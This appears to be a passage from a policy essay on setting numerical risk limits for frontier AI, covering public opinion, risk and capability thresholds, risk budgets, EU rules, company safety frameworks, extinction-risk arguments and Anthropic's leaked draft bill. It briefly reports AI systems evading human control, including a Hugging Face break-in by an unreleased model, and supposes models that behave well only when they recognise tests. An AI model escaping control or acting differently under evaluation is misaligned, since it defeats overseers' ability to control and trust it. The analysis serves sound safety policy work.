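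Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan found in 2021 that part of this demand comes from overconfidence. Most people think they drive better than average, so a car that is somewhat safer than the average driver seems to them less safe than driving themselves. That belief is a poor basis for a safety standard, since most of the people saved would be ones who overrate their own driving. But it still affects who will buy or ride in the cars, and a regulator who ignores it may approve a technology that few people use.

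The British government commissioned six workshops in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk, half of them with people who don't drive. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) reports that participants became more comfortable with the careful-driver standard once they understood that it was higher than the average. They also tended to assume that a careful driver would have avoided almost any crash they heard about, and if the standard meant that, no car could meet it. Opinium (2026), which polled 2,050 British adults in March, found that the public had limited trust in driverless vehicles but didn't reject them outright. People in the West Midlands, where companies have tested the vehicles, were more open to them.

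Americans are wary of AI in general. In a Pew Research Center survey from June 2025, 57% of American adults rated AI's risks to society as high, and only 25% rated its benefits as high. In a Gallup survey the same year, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development.

These answers show that most people would trade some speed for safety, but not how much. Suppose a diagnostic system would save 1,000 lives a year. Delaying it for a two-month safety test would lead to about 170 deaths, and a two-year test would lead to 2,000. Someone could give the majority's answer to Gallup's question but support only the shorter test. The word "AI" also covers both this diagnostic system and a model that can break into computer networks, and the two may need very different rules.

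A poll can't establish how likely a disaster is, either. If most people expect one, that is a reason to investigate and explain the evidence, but it doesn't change the probability. A majority also can't consent on behalf of the people who would bear the risk. If 80% of patients approved of the scheduling agent, the minority with mixed-language records would still have a complaint.

Public concern can still justify stricter rules than the statistics alone support. After four teenagers died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain began licensing companies that run adventure activities for young people, although the historical death rate was low. HSE says this was because society expects a very high standard of care from those who take charge of children. This is a judgment about responsibility, and the public has as much authority to make it as any expert.

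The workshop participants also wanted the government to set the standard and independent bodies to check compliance, and they said they distrusted information that came straight from manufacturers. Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* describes a similar system in the nuclear, food, drug and aviation industries, where government agencies decide how much risk is acceptable and companies have to prove that they meet the requirement. Behrens and Özcan found that AI companies mostly governed themselves.

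## Setting a limit on catastrophic risk from frontier AI

Driverless cars crash often enough for regulators to compare them with human drivers. Frontier AI has no such record for catastrophes, so a government that wants to limit the risk must choose something else to measure. It could limit the estimated risk, a model's dangerous abilities, or the computing power used to train it.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

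A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, such as a 1 in 100,000 chance per year that a model helps someone kill 1,000 people. A capability threshold is a limit defined by what a model can do, such as guiding a beginner through making a biological weapon. A designer whose model crosses a capability threshold must add safeguards before going ahead.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) favors risk thresholds over capability thresholds in principle because they concern the harm itself. A capability is only a proxy for harm, so a company may restrict a harmless ability or overlook a dangerous one. Risk thresholds also let a company compare different dangers. If it accepts a 1 in 100,000 chance of 1,000 deaths from a cyberattack, it has no obvious reason to accept ten times that chance from a biological attack. Setting the limit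 in advance also prevents a company from deciding, after seeing the results, that the risk was acceptable.

In practice they recommended relying mainly on capability thresholds, because nobody could estimate the risks reliably. There were few past incidents to learn from, and researchers had a poor understanding of why AI systems fail. Companies knew what their models could do, while governments knew more about who might misuse them. A company eager to release a model could also choose assumptions that produced a low estimate, and a fixed limit would give it more reason to do so.

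Their solution was to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. Suppose a model may add at most 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of a successful biological attack. Its designer expects 100 people a year to seek the model's help with an attack, and expects the safeguards to stop 99 of them. The remaining person's chance of succeeding because of the model must be no more than 1 in 100,000. The designer works out how capable the model would have to be to exceed that chance, and tests whether it is that capable.

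The same example shows how a capability threshold can go out of date. If 1,000 people a year seek help instead of 100, ten get past the safeguards, and the unchanged model carries ten times the permitted risk. Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether an ability could cause a disaster and neglected how likely that was, which can instead make a threshold too strict.

They wanted risk estimates to inform decisions without determining them. A company that exceeded a risk threshold might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run further tests. That is reasonable while the estimates are poor, but a board that wants to release a model can easily dismiss a high estimate. Notifying a regulator with the power to stop the release would be a much stronger check.

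### What has changed since 2024

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, April 2026), a review, reports that capability thresholds are still the usual test. Researchers have proposed ways to connect these thresholds to numerical levels of risk and to specific accident scenarios. The review warns that without this connection, companies struggle to justify their choice of safeguards. Capability thresholds also work poorly for some harms, such as violations of fundamental rights, because a test of a model's performance may not reveal them.

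At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies voluntarily promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk. Under laws such as California's SB 53, a company that ignores its own published threshold may now face a penalty.

There is also more evidence now about AI systems evading human control. Koessler and colleagues called it a "more speculative concern" that systems might do this and cause large-scale harm. The Hugging Face incident two years later was the sort of near miss that their paper urged companies to record. If companies disclosed, for instance, that five of 10,000 comparable tests had ended in a break-in, a regulator could estimate the rate at 1 in 2,000. The regulator would still have to estimate how often a break-in leads to a catastrophe, but the break-in rate would be based on observed cases. Risk estimates for escapes could therefore come to deserve more weight than those for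 biological attacks, where there are far fewer cases to count.

### A risk budget

A limit for society as a whole doesn't tell a designer how safe one model must be. Imagine that a government will accept a yearly chance of an AI catastrophe of at most 1 in 10,000. Ten designers each release five models a year, and each model stays in use for one year. If the 50 models share the limit equally, each may carry a yearly risk of

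(1 / 10,000) ÷ (10 × 5) = 1 / 500,000

Without this division, a designer might think it enough to keep the risk from each of its own models below 1 in 10,000. Fifty such models would together create a risk of about 1 in 200.

Koessler and colleagues also argue, in general terms, that a limit should be stricter the fewer scenarios it covers. American rules for rocket launches used to set separate limits of 30 in a million for flying debris, toxic gas and blast. Regulators later replaced them with a single limit of 1 in 10,000, about the sum of the three.

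Each model's share also shrinks as the number of models grows. If each designer also used five unreleased models internally, the share would fall to 1 in 1 million. The budget should include those models, because an unreleased one did most of the damage at Hugging Face. A regulator could give larger shares to models with more valuable uses.

**Proving compliance.** A designer would need about 1.5 million independent trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that its model is within the risk limit, by the calculation that RAND applied to driverless cars. Each trial would have to reproduce a year of use by all the model's customers, including those who try to misuse it. Nobody can do that even once before release. The trials would also not be independent, because a repeated test would miss the same failures each time, and a model that recognises tests could behave well in all of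 them.

Engineers usually reach very low failure rates by combining safeguards. If three independent safeguards each fail once in 80 attempts, all three fail on about one attempt in 512,000. The designer can feasibly check each safeguard's failure rate with around 240 failure-free trials. If one dangerous attempt is expected each year, the model is just within its risk budget.

The weakest assumption here is that the three safeguards fail independently. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that one flaw defeats all three, the model uses about 50 times its share of the risk limit. Such a flaw is plausible when the safeguards are AI models that the same company trained in the same way. A regulator should therefore examine how the safeguards could fail together at least as closely as how often each one fails.

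A risk budget works better for rejecting models than for approving them. No designer can prove that its model's risk is below a budget of 1 in 500,000, but if a designer's own safety team estimates the risk at 1 in 1,000, the model is over budget by a factor of 500. Even a large error in that estimate wouldn't change the decision to reject the model.

### Residual risk in European law

Neither of the main European rules sets a numerical limit on risk. Article 9 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include some medical software and probably the hospital's scheduling agent. It requires that the remaining risk from each hazard, and from the system overall, "is judged to be acceptable". It also requires designers to remove or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible. Read literally, that is stricter than the British ALARP test, which takes cost into account.

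Article 9 gives no method for judging which risks are acceptable. A designer could use cost-benefit analysis and accept the scheduling agent, or set a ceiling on each patient's risk and reject the agent because of the danger to patients with mixed-language records. Until regulators, standards bodies or courts settle the method, the outcome will depend largely on which one the designer picks.

Separate rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which are large-scale risks that arise from those models' abilities. The European Commission describes the accompanying code of practice as a voluntary tool for showing compliance.

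The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the relevant part of the code, sets out the procedure. Before releasing a model, a provider must:

1. identify the systemic risks
2. analyse each one
3. decide whether the risks are acceptable
4. if they are not, add safeguards and start again.

The provider's framework must describe and justify its criteria for accepting risk, including a set of risk tiers, and list the safeguards each tier would require. It must also estimate when the provider's models will exceed the highest tier they have reached so far. This forecast is useful because safeguards can take longer to build than a model takes to train.

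CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities. Providers choose how much risk to accept, but they must set the limit in advance and can't quietly raise it just before a launch. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, they must also leave a safety margin for gaps in testing and for safeguards that people may get around.

This sets when providers decide how much risk to accept, but not how much they may accept. One provider could accept a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 and another 1 in 1 million, and both could follow the procedure. If all ten designers in the earlier example chose 1 in 1,000 for each model, their 50 models would together create a yearly risk of about 5%. The code leaves each provider to judge its own risks and has no equivalent of the shared budget.

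The experts who led the drafting expected these rules to cover about 5 to 15 providers. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the act's threshold of 10^25 computing operations within a few years. With 500 models in use, each model's equal share of the invented risk budget would be 1 in 5 million. Many of those models would be well behind the frontier and much less dangerous, so a regulator would do better to reserve most of the budget for the few that pose the most risk.

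### What company frameworks promise

The companies' own frameworks are the main place to look for an actual limit. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined the twelve frameworks that companies published after the Seoul summit. They scored each one on 65 weighted criteria adapted from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave reasons and suggested improvements for every score.

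Anthropic had the highest overall score (34%) and Cohere the lowest (8%), with a median of 18%. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion.

| Area | Median score | Score with the best existing practices |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
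| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Companies could therefore triple the median score using existing practices. The gap is largest in governance, where the remedies are already familiar from other industries. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit.

All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" with no stated way to measure them. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* was more specific, defining severe harm as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or costing hundreds of billions of dollars. But it didn't set a maximum probability for such harm, which a risk threshold also needs.

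*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a good test of whether a threshold is specific enough: different evaluators with the same resources should agree on whether a model has crossed it. A promise to avoid "unacceptable" risk fails that test. Companies also left themselves a lot of discretion by saying they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development. Some weakened their commitments between versions without clearly explaining why.

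The scores measure only what companies wrote down, so a careful company with a short document would score badly, and one that ignored its own detailed document would score well. The researchers work for SaferAI and used the organisation's own proposed framework as the benchmark. They also checked whether commitments were present but did not judge their quality. But the finding on risk tolerance doesn't depend much on the scoring, because anyone can check whether a framework states a probability.

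### Added risk or total risk

Some of the frameworks limit only the risk that a model adds to what already exists. Koessler and colleagues think this is usually right for dangers that predate AI, such as cyberattacks, because a company isn't responsible for every attack in the world. They would state the added risk in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. For new dangers, such as a model escaping human control, there is no earlier risk to subtract.

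The case for measuring added risk is that it shows what a company's decision changes. If criminals can get equally good help from a competitor's model, a company that withholds its own prevents little harm and gives up all the benefits of releasing it.

It is hard to choose the starting point for measuring added risk. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies compare their models with human experts, the state of the world at some earlier time, their own previous models or competitors' models. If the starting point keeps moving, total risk can grow without any single increase looking serious, which some researchers call the "boiling frog" problem. Suppose the yearly chance of a major attack is 1%, and each new model raises it by a tenth of its current level. After 20 models, the yearly chance is 6.7%.

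Comparing models with those of competitors causes a second problem, even if nothing changes over time. Imagine two companies with similar models.

| Models on the market | Yearly chance of a major attack |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1% |
| Only company A's | 3% |
| Only company B's | 3% |
| Both | 3.1% |

Each company can truthfully say that its model adds only 0.1 percentage points, because the other model is already available. Together the two models add 2.1 points, and no one is held responsible for the remaining 1.9. Koessler and colleagues describe a worse version, in which each company acts recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to.

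European transport regulators avoid the first problem with a rule, known by its French initials GAMAB, that requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as existing ones. Twenty models that each met this standard would not raise the risk. The rule would be hard to apply to frontier AI, though, because a more capable model usually brings new dangers as well as benefits.

A government needs both measures because they suit different decisions. A company deciding alone can reasonably consider how much risk its own release would add. A regulator can restrict both companies at once, so it should use the risk budget to limit the total increase in risk from all frontier models, measured from a fixed point such as the level of risk before they existed. When assessing company A's model, the regulator would then check whether both companies' models together stay within the limit, and A couldn't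 use B's release as an excuse.

### Nuclear and aviation limits

Regulators often copy limits from other industries. Under the goals that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted in 1986, an accident at a nuclear reactor should add no more than 0.1% to the average neighbor's risk of sudden accidental death from other causes. That risk was about 5 in 10,000 a year, so the limit was about 1 in 2 million a year. The commission reasoned that living near a reactor shouldn't make anyone noticeably less safe. Britain's nuclear regulator uses the same limits for members of the public as the Health and Safety Executive (HSE).

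In American aviation, a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Regulators derived this limit from past accident rates. Serious accidents had happened about once in a million flight-hours, and failures of aircraft systems had caused about a tenth of them. Regulators allowed new aircraft one accident from system failures in 10 million hours, assumed that a plane has about 100 possible system failures that could destroy it, and allowed each a hundredth of that rate.

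Testing a plane for a billion hours would take 114,000 years, so engineers instead calculate its failure rate from the known reliability of the parts and the way backup systems work together. AI designers can divide up a risk limit as aviation does, but they cannot yet prove in the same way that a design meets it, because they have no comparable figures for the parts of a neural network.

Limits on the risk of large accidents also vary widely in other industries. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100 billion, a 100,000-fold difference. Part of the difference arises because the limits cover different activities, including transporting dangerous substances in Britain and fixed installations in Switzerland. A legislator could therefore find precedents for very different limits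 on AI risk.

### Russell's limit on extinction risk

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has proposed that the risk of human extinction from AI should be no more than about 1 in 100 million a year. He argues that society already requires nuclear meltdowns to be very unlikely, and that the limit for extinction should be much lower because extinction would be incomparably worse.

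For each person alive, Russell's limit would be 100 times stricter than the risk HSE calls broadly acceptable. But extinction would kill everyone at once. With 8 billion people, a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 100 million means 80 expected deaths a year. A risk of 1 in 1 million would mean 8,000, and the 1 in 10,000 in the invented budget would mean 800,000. A government could reasonably accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of an accident that kills 1,000 people, but not of one that kills everybody. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, a loss that expected deaths don't include.

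Industry leaders' estimates are far above this limit. In 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei put the chance that AI goes very badly at 25%. His estimate includes outcomes short of extinction. But even if extinction accounted for only a hundredth of that risk, spread over 25 years, the yearly risk of extinction would be about 1 in 10,000, which is 10,000 times Russell's limit.

The obvious objection is that no company could prove it had complied. Shared among 50 models, the limit would be 1 in 5 billion each, and showing that a model met it by testing alone would take 15 billion trials. In practice, the rule would ban frontier AI until someone found a way to prove mathematically that a design was safe. Russell accepts much of this. He argues that developers should have to show their systems are safe before deploying them, and he has long worked on designs that might make such proofs possible. The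 disagreement is mostly about what to do until a proof exists. A ban would avoid the risk but also prevent the medicines and other benefits that AI might bring.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

The economist Charles Jones put those benefits on the other side of the scale in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In a simple version of the model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of extinction. Society can use AI for *T* years, then stop and keep the gains. It chooses *T* to maximise

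e^(−δT) × u(c₀ × e^(gT))

Here δ is the yearly risk, *g* is the growth rate, c₀ is initial consumption, and *u* is how much people value being alive with a given level of consumption. The first part is the chance of surviving *T* years, and the second is how good life will be for the survivors.

Society should continue as long as another year's growth is worth more than the risk. Let *v* be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The best time to stop is when

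v = g / δ = 10

Jones assumes *v* starts at 6. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less need for extra money. How fast it rises depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people consume more.

| γ | Years of using AI | Consumption at the end | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times higher | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% higher | 4.4% |
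| 3 | 2.4 | 27% higher | 2.4% |

A small change in one assumption lowers the acceptable risk from 1 in 3 to less than 1 in 20. When γ is 2 or more, there is a limit to how much money can improve life. Under the γ = 2 assumptions, even unlimited wealth would not justify a single gamble with more than a 1 in 7 chance of extinction.

Jones also considers an AI that lengthens lives by curing diseases. People would accept considerably more risk from such an AI, because they would be risking lives to save lives rather than to increase consumption. This is the best argument against very strict limits, since during a delay people would also die of diseases the AI could have cured.

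All these risks are far higher than Russell's limit. In the model, 10% growth justifies starting to use AI whenever the yearly risk is below 1.7%. That threshold would fall to 1 in 100 million only if a year of life were worth 10 million years of consumption instead of six. Someone who gives great weight to future generations might defend a figure that high. Others would reject the calculation because the people who would die never agreed to the risk.

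The simple model makes two assumptions that matter for policy. It fixes the yearly risk at 1%, so waiting for better safeguards has no value in the model. If five years of research could cut the risk to 0.1%, waiting might easily be better than starting now. It also assumes that society can stop whenever it likes, which would be difficult once companies and armies depended on AI. The model is more useful for showing which assumptions most affect the answer than for setting a legal limit.

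### The trigger in Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's draft federal bill, which leaked in October 2026, sets its threshold by the size of the harm and gives no numerical probability. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

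The bill grew out of proposals Anthropic had published in June. They would have let governments block models that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", according to *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* (The Next Web). *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* (Tom's Hardware) reports that an Anthropic spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies".

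Critics first attacked the draft bill's threshold, which Truthdig's *AI Industry Leader Wants 50 Free Kills* (2026) said would tolerate dozens of projected deaths before the government could step in. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered that the figures came from California law, that companies would still be liable for smaller harms, and that it was probably time to re-evaluate the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and responds that earlier thresholds were a political compromise. Mowshowitz thinks incidents like the one at Hugging Face make it easier to argue for lower ones.

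The figures' origin in California's SB 53 is a weak defence of using them in Anthropic's draft. SB 53 uses them to define the catastrophic risks that companies must plan for and write about, so a high figure there spares companies some paperwork. In Anthropic's draft, a high figure would stop the government from blocking a model that was likely to kill 40 people. Liability for those deaths would compensate some families afterwards, but it wouldn't block the model.

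The word "imminent" may matter more than the casualty threshold. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a million deaths next year has an expected toll of 1,000, yet its developer could argue that the harm was not imminent. A model that was about to help someone injure 51 people would qualify. HSE's limit for major industrial sites also starts at 50 deaths, but it sets a maximum probability of 1 in 5,000 a year, so a regulator could act long before a disaster was close.

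Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block a model. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the independent evaluators. The court would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

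Cimino compared the process to urgent action on workplace and chemical hazards, and said the power to halt a model needs safeguards against abuse. This concern is legitimate because an administration could use that power to punish a company it disliked. Mowshowitz replied that mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterwards.

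The costs of the two possible mistakes favor Mowshowitz's order of events. Suppose a two-week pause costs $500 million and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. Pausing the model while the court decides is worthwhile as long as the chance of a catastrophe in those two weeks is above 1 in 2,000. A short time limit on the pause and a quick hearing would protect companies from most of the abuse that Cimino fears.

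The evidence for such a decision would come mainly from evaluators whom the developer could choose and pay. These evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. But they could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, so only Congress could tighten the rules.

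Hashim praises the draft's provisions on companies' security, failures to contain a model, and AI that automates AI research. Cimino promised to revise the wording on state laws and said Anthropic wanted states to keep a role in setting standards for evaluators.

A better trigger would combine the size of a disaster with its probability. Congress could let the Commerce Department order a short pause when credible evidence put the yearly chance of 50 or more deaths above a stated level, and set lower levels for larger disasters. HSE's 1 in 5,000 would be one starting point for the 50-death threshold. Officials would often have to rely on capability tests to judge whether a model exceeded the limit, and the department would need the power to update those tests as models changed.
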